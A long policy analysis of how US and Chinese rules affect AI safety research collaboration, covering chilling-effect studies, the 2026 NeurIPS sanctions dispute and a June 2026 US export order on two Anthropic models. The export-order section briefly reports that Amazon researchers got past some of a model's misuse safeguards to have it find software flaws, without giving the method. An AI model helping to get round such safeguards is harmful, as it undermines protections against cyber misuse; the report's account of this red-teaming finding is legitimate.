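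The government also signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably to be based in Shanghai. On 9 September 2026, the Russian news agency Sputnik reported, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that China's progress in AI was partly due to openness and cooperation, and that the two AI powers, China and the United States, should work together more. She was answering American accusations that Chinese firms had copied American models, so her remarks were partly a defence.

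Publishing models and restricting their makers' travel can be compatible policies, because the weights give foreigners a finished product but not the engineers' knowledge of how to build the next one. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) quotes the consultancy Trivium, which took the border rules as a sign of how serious China is about stopping transfers of "key tech and technical knowledge". Foreign safety researchers may therefore find it easier to obtain a Chinese paper or model than to meet the person who could explain it.

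Beijing justifies these rules mainly on security grounds. It said the 2020 export restrictions protect "national economic security", and the border rules cite sovereignty, security and development. Officials also present the border rules as a service to travellers. In China Daily's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026), a professor at the national police university says travel warnings and clearer ways to seek redress will give citizens more confidence abroad. The CAC said the measures target illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary people with legitimate reasons to travel.

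Not everyone was reassured. A Beijing resident quoted in *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) felt no panic until social media filled with warnings about 15 September. This is only one anecdote, but it fits Penney's account of chilling effects, in which people take their cue from those around them. Scientists have felt similar pressure. The Wire China reported that, after the NeurIPS dispute, some feared that submitting papers to the conference would look "politically incorrect".

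Foreign critics mostly argue that the travel limits will fail to keep talent in China. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) quotes Damien Ma, director of the think tank Carnegie China, as saying that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) summarises a September Bloomberg report suggesting that ambitious specialists may have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving. If many leave before they are important enough to need permission, China will lose some of the people it is trying to keep.

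## Measured effects on collaboration, citation and output

The best count of joint American and Chinese work on AI safety, by Bucknall and colleagues, ends in 2022, before many of the current rules took effect. They left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete. They counted a paper by American, Chinese and British researchers once for China and once for Britain. China remained the Americans' largest foreign partner throughout the China Initiative. The initiative's prosecutions may still have had a chilling effect, since Chinese AI research was growing quickly and joint work might have grown faster without them.

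No newer count of safety papers by country appears to exist. More recent figures cover AI researchers in general, and the studies of cause and effect cover science more broadly.

### Where AI researchers work

In 2025, 41% of leading AI researchers (those with a paper accepted at NeurIPS) worked in China and 34% in the United States, according to *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, Carnegie Endowment, September 2026). In 2022, 27% worked in China and 46% in the United States.

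The conference accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors in 2025, and Ma and Yang traced the careers of just over 10,000 of those authors. Their data came from OpenReview, the conference's submission platform, where researchers enter their own career histories (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). Authors who keep a full profile may differ from the rest. The 2022 edition of the study also used a much smaller random sample, so the change of method could account for part of the swing.

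The Economist calculated that 29% of NeurIPS authors in 2019 had begun their studies in China, compared with 51% in 2025, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). The same article cites the research data company Digital Science, which counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States.

More Chinese researchers now stay in China. Of the NeurIPS authors who took their first degree there, 69% worked in the country in 2025, up from 57% in 2022. Ma and Yang suggest two causes, a booming Chinese job market and tighter American visa rules, but a headcount can't separate their effects. In KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, the Carnegie researcher Matt Sheehan emphasized jobs. He said that doing the best AI research had required a move to the United States five or ten years earlier, but that China now has plenty of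 openings. Stanford HAI, an AI research institute, studied more than 200 researchers at DeepSeek and found that over half had never left China for their schooling.

In the Carnegie sample, the United States still gains 2,145 more of these researchers than it loses. Among those who work there, the share who earned their first degree in China rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, described American strength in AI as lasting and built on Chinese talent. Rules that frighten scientists of Chinese origin can therefore affect a large part of the American AI workforce, including people who never co-author with anyone in China.

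### How to separate scrutiny from everything else

A simple before-and-after comparison is especially unreliable for these years because the pandemic, visa refusals, arrests of academics and tighter university rules could all have disrupted joint work by 2021. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) reports that China's international joint papers fell sharply that year, and that those with the United States fell most. It attributes most of the fall to fewer Chinese and Chinese American scholars working with colleagues in China, but adds that this needs more study.

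Economists deal with the problem by a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in a similar group that the policy should not have affected. Suppose 100 American scientists who have Chinese co-authors publish 500 papers in the year before an investigation begins and 450 in the year after it, a fall of 10%. Another 100 scientists, whose foreign co-authors are all European, go from 400 papers to 380, a fall of 5%. The pandemic and other general troubles presumably cost both groups about 5%, which leaves 5 percentage points that the investigation might explain:

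(450 − 500) ÷ 500 − (380 − 400) ÷ 400 = −10% − (−5%) = −5 percentage points

This calculation works only if both groups would have changed by the same percentage without the investigation. Economists look for support for this assumption in the earlier years. If the groups moved together until the investigation began, they would probably have continued to do so without it. But this check can't detect a later shock that affects only one group. If Chinese laboratories closed for longer than European ones during the pandemic, the calculation would wrongly include the lost work in the investigation's estimated effect.

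### Medical research under scrutiny

The most detailed study of American scrutiny covers the life sciences. On 20 August 2018 Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, wrote to universities about undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021 the inquiries that followed had involved at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions. Of these cases, 90% concerned money or activities in China. Some scientists lost their funding or their jobs.

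*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examined the much larger number of scientists with Chinese partners. It covered 35,140 senior life scientists at American institutions who had written at least one paper with someone in China between 2010 and 2014. The comparison group was 78,086 scientists who had foreign co-authors in those years but none in China up to 2018. The study followed both groups from 2015 to 2021 and took 2019 as the first year in which the inquiries could have affected publications.

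Relative to the comparison group, scientists with Chinese partners published 2.1% fewer medical papers after 2018, and their medical papers received 10.1% fewer citations. For someone who writes six papers a year, a 2.1% drop is about one paper fewer every eight years. The citation loss is more serious but harder to interpret, because the study could not determine whether the papers had become weaker or other scientists had become less willing to cite them.

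Several results suggest that scrutiny was at least part of the cause. The two groups moved together before 2019, and the gap opened that year, before the pandemic. It was wider in fields that depended more on NIH money and in fields with more joint US-Chinese papers. But the Justice Department launched the China Initiative in the same year as the NIH inquiries, so the study cannot separate their effects.

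The losses also extended far beyond the people under investigation. Scientists at universities with publicly known cases did no worse than scientists elsewhere. The 214 people investigated equal only 0.6% of the group with Chinese partners, so even if all of them had belonged to that group and stopped publishing, its output would have fallen by roughly 0.6%, unless they were unusually productive. If the count of cases is nearly complete, scientists whom NIH never investigated must account for most of the lost papers. This is some of the best evidence for a chilling effect on science, and it suggests that the effect on the number of papers was real but small.

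*The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* (2022), a working paper, estimates in an appendix that papers with Chinese co-authors fell by about 6% relative to a comparison group, and citations to those papers by more than a third. Purely American papers rose by about 1%, while papers with other foreign partners fell slightly, so scientists did not simply replace Chinese colleagues with other foreign ones. The figures for joint work probably exaggerate the drop. By definition, nobody in the comparison group had written with anyone in China before 2019, so their number of Chinese joint papers could only stay at zero or rise.

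### Students, citations and careers

Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, studied effects in both countries and across the sciences. They date the rise in tension from 2016 and end their analysis in 2019, which keeps the pandemic out of the results. But "tension" includes campaign speeches, tariffs, visa decisions and prosecutions, so the study can't isolate the effect of any one rule.

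The study's data on students come from ORCID, a website where academics post their CVs. The study used names to identify students of Chinese ethnicity among 129,223 people who began doctorates between 2008 and 2019. After 2016 these students became 3.5 percentage points less likely than others to choose an American university, a fall of 15% from the average. The drop was 5.8 points for graduates of the best universities. The study estimates that about 5,760 Chinese students who would otherwise have started American doctorates by 2019 did not.

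Most of the change benefited other English-speaking countries, and enrolment in China did not rise. Some contact may therefore have moved rather than disappeared, since a Chinese student working on interpretability in Toronto can still write papers with Americans. Ethnically Chinese students with earlier degrees from outside China also became less likely to choose the United States, by 2.3 points. Visa rules aimed at Chinese citizens would not have affected many of them, so the paper infers that a hostile climate also played a part.

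Flynn and colleagues examined the references in 2.1 million papers by research teams in China. The share of references to American papers fell by 1.4 percentage points relative to the share that went to British papers. This fall was equal to 6.5% of the American share, or 10% for references to recent work. Relative to British teams, American teams cited Chinese research about as often as before.

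The citation result may not reflect a particular reluctance to cite Americans. The paper's percentages imply that Chinese teams gave about 21% of their references to American work and 4% to British work. If they had cut references to both countries by 8%, perhaps because Chinese science was improving, the American share would have fallen by 1.7 points and the British share by 0.3, which would produce the 1.4-point gap. But the two shares moved in parallel until 2016 and then separated suddenly, whereas an improvement in Chinese science would probably have been gradual.

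The effects on output were uneven too. Compared with 129,032 similar colleagues, 29,587 ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States saw their output fall by between 2% and 6%, depending on the measure, and became about 7% more likely to stop publishing. In China, scientists who had relied heavily on American research published about as much as those who had relied on British research.

The results behind that average differed by field. Biologists in China who relied on American work published 13% less than those who relied on British work, while physicists who relied on American work published 17.5% more. Output in engineering and computing combined fell by an estimated 5.7%, but the evidence for this was weak. The researchers wanted to examine AI separately, but the sample was too small.

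### Changing the subject

Scientists can also respond to scrutiny by moving to a safer topic. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied 6,926 American scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013. It matched them with 13,685 scientists who had similar careers and grants but whose foreign partners were all in other countries.

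From 2019, the scientists with Chinese partners received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the comparison group. The study can't show whether they applied for fewer grants or reviewers rejected more of their applications. By the end of 2021, 92% of them were still publishing, compared with 95% of the comparison group.

The study measured changes of topic by comparing the journals each scientist cited in new papers with those cited in earlier years. Scientists with Chinese partners moved further from their old subjects after 2018. Those who kept their subjects lost federal funding relative to similar scientists without Chinese partners, while those who moved had no significant loss. But moving did not clearly protect junior scientists or those of Asian descent. In the fields that most people were leaving, such as nanotechnology and electronics, those who moved lost even more.

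It is hard to know whether changing topics protected scientists' funding, because they chose whether to switch. Those who switched may have had better connections or more flexible laboratories. The study addressed part of this problem by showing that many scientists switched before they won a new grant, so the new money had not caused their switch.

An American AI safety researcher who had tested Chinese models with a colleague in Shanghai might switch to testing American models alone and publish just as much. Each country would then know less about the other's systems, but counts of papers would not show the loss.

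### Fear among scientists of Chinese origin

Fear is much more widespread than any measured loss of output. In the *Caught in the crossfire* survey, 72% of respondents did not feel safe as academic researchers, 65% worried about collaborating with China and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Of those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more.

Of the 445 people who wanted to avoid grants, some 84% feared legal liability for mistakes on forms, and 66% feared that their Chinese collaborations would put them under suspicion. The first fear fits the traditional legal account of chilling effects, so simpler forms and a promise not to prosecute honest mistakes might bring some of these scientists back. These changes would do less for those who think that having a Chinese co-author is enough to make them suspects.

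Engineers and computer scientists were more inclined than others to avoid federal grants. The difference disappeared after controlling for fear of doing research, which suggests that fear explains it.

These percentages are probably too high for the whole population, and the researchers warn that the likely biases exaggerate the harm. They ran the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group formed after Gang Chen's arrest, and frightened people may have been more willing to answer. Respondents also had sources of distress other than scrutiny, since 83% had been insulted outside work in the previous year.

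In a 2021 survey by Lee and Li, which Flynn and colleagues cite, 50.7% of scientists of Chinese ethnicity in the United States reported considerable fear of government surveillance, compared with 11.7% of other scientists. The difference is too large to attribute to general anxiety about politics.

Scientists who think about leaving the United States rarely do. *Caught in the crossfire* also used the addresses on 2.3 million papers to track scientists of Chinese origin who returned to China. The number of junior scientists returning was four to five times its 2005–2010 level by 2018, and five to six times that level in most fields by 2021. Returns therefore sped up after the China Initiative began, but they were already rising, and the vast majority of scientists of Chinese origin stayed in the United States.

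Interviews help explain how fear reduces exchange. Jia and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists, about half of them of Chinese heritage. NIH had suspended funding for two of them, and one of the two nearly had to close the laboratory. Others knew they could legally keep working with their Chinese partners but thought any reporting error might bring an investigation. They also had to keep asking administrators about changing rules. Several felt they had to choose between federal money and their partners in China.

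The few who felt largely unaffected were not of Chinese heritage. Many of the 12 were reluctant to start new projects with China. Because papers appear years after a project begins, the estimates that end in 2021 may understate the eventual loss.

### The Entity List

Evidence on the Entity List would be particularly useful because the list does not restrict collaboration limited to fundamental research. If a university's open joint papers declined after it was listed, the cause would more likely be caution than the licensing rules.

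*The impact of Economic Sanctions towards China-US Scientific collaboration*, by Lu and Xiao, examines seven Chinese universities often called the Seven Sons of National Defence. Lu and Xiao describe the universities as civilian, although the name reflects their long-standing ties to the defence industry. A preliminary analysis of more than 300,000 publication records suggests that the universities built increasingly close partnerships with American institutions in the 2000s and that American sanctions since 2018 disrupted those partnerships.

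The list's effect is hard to isolate because the Commerce Department added several of the seven universities in 2020, the same year the pandemic began and Proclamation 10043 barred many of their graduates from American universities. A more convincing study would compare the seven with unlisted Chinese universities similar in size, subject and military ties, though few such universities may exist.

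Studies of companies on the U.S. Entity List disagree about how listing affects patenting. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* reports that firms applied for more patents after they were listed, while other economists, using an international patent database, found that listing reduced both the number and the quality of patents. Neither result shows whether the firms' scientists still wrote papers with Americans.

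### Which rules the studies can isolate

| Study | Who or what it compares | Main result | Rule or pressure it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | US life scientists with Chinese partners and those with other foreign partners | 2.1% fewer medical papers, 10.1% fewer citations | NIH inquiries, mixed with the China Initiative |
| Flynn and colleagues | Students and scientists of Chinese ethnicity and others; references to American and British papers | 15% fall in the chance of starting a US doctorate; 2–6% less output in the US | None: all tension since 2016 |
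| Li and colleagues | US scientists with Chinese partners and those with other foreign partners | 17.5% less federal funding | None: all tension since 2018 |
| *Caught in the crossfire* | No comparison group | 45% of past grant holders want to avoid federal grants | Fear of federal investigation, by respondents' own account |
| Lu and Xiao | Seven Chinese universities over more than 20 years | Partnerships apparently disrupted | Entity List, mixed with visa rules and the pandemic |

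None of these studies measures the effect of influence registration laws. The data in the three largest studies end before the British and Canadian registration schemes began in 2025 and 2026, and before the American funding bans of 2026 and China's new border rules. No study in the table examines AI safety research separately.

### From biomedicine to AI safety

Losses will probably be smaller in AI safety than in medicine. Several scientists Jia and colleagues interviewed had relied on equipment and laboratories in China, but much safety research needs only a model and computing power, and anyone can download an open-weight Chinese model without a partner in China. Safety researchers also post most of their papers as free preprints. Still, Chinese teams cited American papers less after 2016 even though most of those papers remained available, so free access doesn't guarantee that researchers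 will use a paper.

AI safety research also depends less on federal grants than biomedical research does. The NIH inquiries had force because scientists relied on NIH money, whereas companies and private donors pay for much of AI safety research.

The working-paper appendix by Jia and colleagues allows a rough comparison of computing with biochemistry and cell biology. NIH helped to fund 13.3% of the computing papers in their data, against 52.6% of those in biochemistry and cell biology. But 9.2% of the computing papers had American and Chinese co-authors, against 6.4% in biochemistry. Based on the study's correlations, computing's lower dependence on NIH would make its citation loss about 7 points smaller than that in biochemistry, and its closer ties with China would make it about 4 points larger. Jia and colleagues estimated the two correlations separately, so these figures can't be added,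 and the computing papers come from life scientists. The figures still show that depending less on federal money does not necessarily protect a field that works closely with China.

Other evidence suggests that AI researchers could be more exposed. Governments regard AI as more sensitive than most medicine. Li and colleagues found that departures from research were concentrated in engineering, computing, mathematics and the physical sciences, and that changing topic did not help in the most sensitive fields. A corporate laboratory may also react more abruptly than a university, because one decision by its lawyers can end joint work for the whole staff. Such a decision would barely show up in the large studies, which rely on published papers and on grant records that cover industry poorly.

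The biomedical method would also need changes. Jia and colleagues treated the last author of each paper as the head of the laboratory. This is the custom in the life sciences, but it is less reliable in AI, especially for company papers with dozens of authors. A study of safety research would also have to include preprints and conference papers, and decide which papers count as safety research.

The small size of the AI safety field is the greatest obstacle to measuring these effects. In the medical study, the standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an estimate, were about 0.5 points for papers and 1.2 points for citations. Standard errors are inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so with a hundredth of the scientists, or about 1,100 people, they would be ten times as large, at 5 and 12 points. Losses as large as those in medicine, 2.1% of papers and 10.1%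 of citations, would then be indistinguishable from chance. A study of a few hundred safety researchers that found no effect would therefore be very weak evidence that the rules had done no harm.

The National Science Foundation's planned ban on work with listed institutions may allow a better test, if it takes effect. Economists could compare American AI researchers funded by the foundation with those funded privately, counting each group's joint preprints with listed Chinese universities before and after the ban starts. If the privately funded researchers' preprints with listed universities fell relative to their preprints with unlisted Chinese universities, that would suggest the ban had also discouraged people it did not cover.

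## The dispute over sanctioned authors at NeurIPS 2026

In March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS, the machine learning conference, barred papers from institutions under US sanctions. Four days later they apologised and narrowed the rule. Much of the process was public, so the case can show how an organisation decides to be cautious, which publication studies can't.

### From the handbook to the apology

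The NeurIPS Foundation, a Californian non-profit, published its handbook for authors and reviewers on 23 March. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), a blog analysis, preserves the original wording. The foundation wrote that US law forbids providing "services", including peer review, editing and publishing, to "individuals representing sanctioned institutions", so it would not accept or publish their papers. It identified these institutions by linking to a search tool run by the Treasury's sanctions office (OFAC). Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that NeurIPS had never before explicitly tied submissions to sanctions.

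On 25 March the China Computer Federation, a professional society, called on Chinese computer scientists to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and submitting papers to it. It also threatened to drop the conference from its directory of recommended conferences and journals unless the organisers promptly corrected the mistake, the newspaper Guangming Daily reported. Many Chinese universities consult that directory when they hire and promote. The Chinese Association of Automation made a similar appeal, according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026).

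Researchers began refusing to serve as reviewers or as area chairs, who oversee the reviewers. Caixin's online digest names two Tencent researchers who declined senior roles and a professor at the University of Illinois who refused to review for the first time since 2020. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no tie to a listed institution or sanctioned country, also refused to review, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026). Most of the people named turned down invitations rather than resigning from posts they already held. Nobody has published a count of those who refused.

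A large refusal to review would have hurt the conference. NeurIPS had more than 20,000 reviewers in 2025, and its main track received 21,575 valid papers, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). If a tenth of the reviewers had refused and submissions had stayed the same, the rest would each have had about 11% more work (1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11).

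On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of science professionals, stopped accepting applications for money to attend NeurIPS 2026. It redirected the funds to Chinese conferences and to international ones that "respect the rights and interests of Chinese scholars". Under CAST's *Statement* (2026), researchers who apply for its project funding can no longer list a NeurIPS 2026 paper among their representative achievements. CAST said it would still recognise a paper's influence if a Chinese scientific society had evaluated it fairly. The statement does not cover how universities treat the papers, although some reports made it sound like a ban on counting them anywhere.

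The organisers apologised on X soon after that statement, according to Baptista, who covered the dispute for Reuters.

### What the organisers changed

In the apology, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers. It said the search tool covered "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than the conference had to follow. The organisers replaced the link with one to the Treasury's strict SDN list and rewrote the rule to match.

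The change was smaller than the reversal several outlets reported. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* still bars papers from any SDN and from anyone the conference "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with an SDN". The conference now says it will consider authors whom the government has categorised as "Non-SDN", but it still claims that peer review is a forbidden service.

The narrower rule still excludes some institutions. *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) put the number of Chinese entities on the SDN list at about 873, though few of them are likely to write machine learning papers. Russian scientists may be more affected, because the United States added Skoltech, a Moscow technology institute that does machine learning research, to the list in August 2022.

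The word "affiliated" may also make the rule broader than the law, since sanctions on an institute do not automatically extend to its staff. For example, a professor at an unlisted university might also hold an unpaid post at a listed institute and submit a paper unrelated to that institute. The organisers could refuse the paper under their rule, even though reviewing it might provide no service to the institute.

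The new text introduces an error by placing OFAC in the State Department. The current handbook from NeurIPS (2026) repeats it by directing authors to "U.S. State DepartmentGuidelines".

### Which lists the Chinese institutions are on

News reports confused three American lists. Tang wrote that NeurIPS had barred institutions on the SDN list, while a shorter item from the same outlet, Yicai (2026), named the Commerce Department's Entity List. Caixin's AI-generated digest wrongly puts Huawei, SenseTime and three other companies on the SDN list.

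Huawei and SenseTime are on a separate Treasury list of companies with alleged ties to China's military or surveillance industries. Americans may not trade those companies' publicly listed securities, but the list does not stop anyone from reviewing their papers. The Treasury's search tool returns results from both lists, so an organiser who looked up Huawei would have found a match but might not have noticed that it concerned securities trading.

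The Star also said two universities, Harbin Institute of Technology and Beihang, were under sanctions from various US agencies. Both are on the Entity List, which the Treasury's tool does not search.

| Institution | SDN list | Treasury's investment list | Entity List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | No | Yes | Yes |
| SenseTime | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | No | No | Yes |
| Beihang University | No | No | Yes |

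So none of the four falls under the revised rule. The two universities arguably did not fall under the original rule either, if "sanctioned" meant appearing in the linked tool's results. But the handbook also mentioned "trade restrictions", and a cautious author at Harbin could easily have concluded that the ban applied there.

### Whether peer review is a service

NeurIPS treats peer review as a service that sanctions law clearly forbids it to provide to an SDN. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* points out that no court has ruled on whether the law forbids this.

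The best argument that review is lawful comes from a 2004 OFAC decision. The Scientist's *US Reverses Journal Embargo* reported that OFAC let the engineering society IEEE keep reviewing papers from embargoed countries as usual. That decision relied on the Berman Amendment's protection for finished works, and a NeurIPS submission is also a finished manuscript when it arrives. Reviewers assess it and the authors may revise it, much as they would for a journal.

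But the 2004 decision concerned authors in embargoed countries, not parties on the SDN list. Morgan Lewis' *OFAC Signals Policy Change on Holding Conferences with Sanctioned Speakers* (2024) describes both the exemption for informational materials and the general ban on providing services to blocked persons. It is not obvious which rule prevails when a reviewer tells an employee of a listed party how to improve an experiment.

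In a more recent case, the Foundation for Global Political Exchange, an American non-profit, asked OFAC in 2022 for permission to invite three SDNs and two people linked to Hezbollah to speak at a conference in Beirut. OFAC refused and the group sued. In November 2024 OFAC withdrew its refusal and decided that letting the five speak was not a prohibited service. Hogan Lovells' *OFAC takes the position that certain kinds of SDN participation* lists the facts that mattered to the decision: the group paid the speakers nothing, provided no travel or lodging, did not train them, and was not acting for anyone else. OFAC also tied the decision to political dialogue.

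NeurIPS would struggle to meet all of those conditions, because its authors pay registration fees, receive detailed technical comments and sometimes teach tutorials. The 2024 decision would support an unpaid talk by a sanctioned scientist better than it would support a reviewed paper. Hogan Lovells adds that the Berman Amendment does not automatically cover people sanctioned under the main counter-terrorism order, because that order also rests on a second statute.

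Ordinary review of a finished paper from an SDN seems defensible, but a volunteer-run conference would be taking a risk that OFAC could remove with a short letter. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that NeurIPS should have disclosed whether it had asked for an exemption. Neither the apology nor the revised rule mentions such a request.

The organisers say the new text is consistent with the policies of IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), but they quote neither policy. IEEE's record casts some doubt on the claim, since it spent months persuading OFAC that its peer review was allowed. ACM does not shut out Chinese science. Its director of publications, Scott Delman, told The Wire China (*The AI Science Separation*, 2026) that authors based in China led 40% of the roughly 40,000 articles it published in 2025. That figure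 doesn't show how ACM would treat a paper from an SDN.

### The earlier dispute over Huawei reviewers

IEEE's brief ban on Huawei reviewers in 2019 took a similar course. IEEE also told its editors not to let Huawei employees handle manuscripts, because showing them unpublished papers might count as an export. Huawei's scientists could still submit papers and attend conferences.

The instructions leaked at the end of May. The China Computer Federation suspended cooperation with IEEE's communications society, and a Peking University professor resigned from two editorial boards. IEEE lifted the ban after the Commerce Department gave it clarification.

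In both disputes an American non-profit read a list too broadly, Chinese scientists threatened to withdraw their labour, and the organisation backed down within a week. IEEE had an answer from the government, whereas NeurIPS changed its own reading of the law and OFAC has issued no clarification. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* argues that this makes the 2026 settlement more fragile, since new lawyers or tougher enforcement could lead the foundation to widen the rule again.

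### Why organisers go too far

An organiser who wrongly reviews a sanctioned institute's paper may face a federal penalty, while wrongly rejecting a lawful paper usually just annoys its author. Lawyers will therefore tend to recommend the broader exclusion, and a search tool that mixes mild and severe restrictions makes it easy to exclude too broadly by accident. Individuals behave similarly. A computer science professor at an American public university told The Wire China that "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side".

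The group excluded from NeurIPS had unusual power because it was so important to the conference. Chinese institutions overtook American ones in the number of papers presented there in 2025, according to an analysis cited by The Wire China, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor. Scientists at sanctioned Russian or Iranian institutes have no such power, and the rule that affects them is still in place.

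It is uncertain how much the Chinese pressure achieved. The apology came soon after the association's statement, but researchers elsewhere had also protested. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, called the original policy "pointless and self-destructive". The organisers describe the broad link as a mistake, not a cautious choice. If so, a competent check by a sanctions lawyer would have prevented the dispute, and Chinese pressure only sped up the correction.

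The episode also doesn't show how often organisers overreach. NeurIPS published its rule, so thousands of people could read it and object. A small safety workshop that quietly left a Huawei researcher off its invitation list would attract no attention, and the researcher might never learn why.

### What followed

The apology did not satisfy CAST, which was still refusing to recognise NeurIPS papers when The Wire China reported on 19 April. There is no public sign that it has relented since. The China Computer Federation had made its threat conditional on a correction and does not appear to have removed NeurIPS from its directory.

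Chinese researchers had until early May to decide whether to submit papers. One told The Wire China that he was undecided because his co-authors worked in different places and faced different pressures. A former area chair said many of his peers would not submit, for fear of harming their careers in China. By then the American rule no longer excluded most of them, but they were worried about the Chinese reaction to it. The legal mistake made in California was therefore still discouraging submissions from China after it had been corrected. The Chinese scientific bodies also began asking organisers of domestic AI conferences how to make those more competitive.

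The boycott was not complete. The 2026 organising committee listed by NeurIPS includes a tutorial chair from Peking University and a track chair from Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. The organisers' conference page does not give the total number of 2026 submissions or a breakdown by country, so it is not yet possible to tell whether Chinese authorship fell.

Even when those figures appear, comparing them with 2025 will require care. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) counted NeurIPS authors by the affiliations they had registered on the submission platform. Their project, AI World, has since changed its method, so an apparent change in authorship could reflect the new method. A better test would compare China's share at NeurIPS with its share at similar conferences whose deadlines also fell after March 2026.

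Safety research is still on the programme. In August NeurIPS (2026) announced 102 workshops, chosen from 454 valid proposals, which it called a significant increase on the year before. Those in Sydney include workshops on the safety and security of AI agents, the scientific foundations of interpretability, and how to verify what agents do. One in Paris covers the security of language models. The list does not show how many Chinese safety researchers will take part. Those who stay away can still post their papers online, but they will miss the reviewers' criticism and the conversations, which are harder to replace.

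The conference opens on 6 December in Sydney, with smaller sites in Atlanta and Paris from 9 to 13 December. The organisers chose Sydney before the dispute began. They say their main aim in allocating places across the three sites is fair access for participants worldwide. A Chinese or Iranian scientist can attend in Sydney or Paris without an American visa.

NeurIPS must follow American sanctions even when it meets abroad, because its foundation is an American organisation. After the handbook appeared, some researchers proposed moving the foundation out of the United States. The move would take it out of direct American jurisdiction, but its American reviewers and chairs would still have to obey the sanctions.

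## The June 2026 US order against foreign access to two AI models

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to block foreigners' access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Unlike the NeurIPS organisers, who had misread a rule and could correct their mistake, Anthropic could not resolve the problem itself. The order lasted 18 days and was the first known use of export controls to restrict access to a particular AI model. It applied equally to safety researchers in Britain, Canada and China.

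### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations for cyber defence. Amazon researchers then got past some of Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software flaws, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An administration official said the government had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release (Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026)).

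On the evening of Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter requiring it to get a licence before sending either model abroad or releasing it to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for every customer. Its older models stayed available.

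The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the flaw was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only minor problems, and later reported that many weaker models could find the same ones. It also said that the Commerce Department's own testing centre, CAISI, considered the safeguards extremely strong. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a large commercial interest in the answer, but the company says Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the concern.

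On 26 June, Lutnick relaxed the order in a new letter that allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, so for four days Anthropic's foreign staff could lawfully use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which Anthropic said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

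The table shows whose access required a licence while the order was in force. Access by Americans never required one, but Anthropic's American customers also lost the models.

| User | Both models, 12–26 June | Mythos 5, 26–30 June | Fable 5, 26–30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen or permanent resident | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's foreign employee | Yes | No | Yes |
| Foreign employee of an approved organisation | Yes | No | Yes |
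| British government tester or Canadian professor | Yes | Yes, unless their organisation was on the list | Yes |

### Does answering a prompt release technology?

Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power (Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

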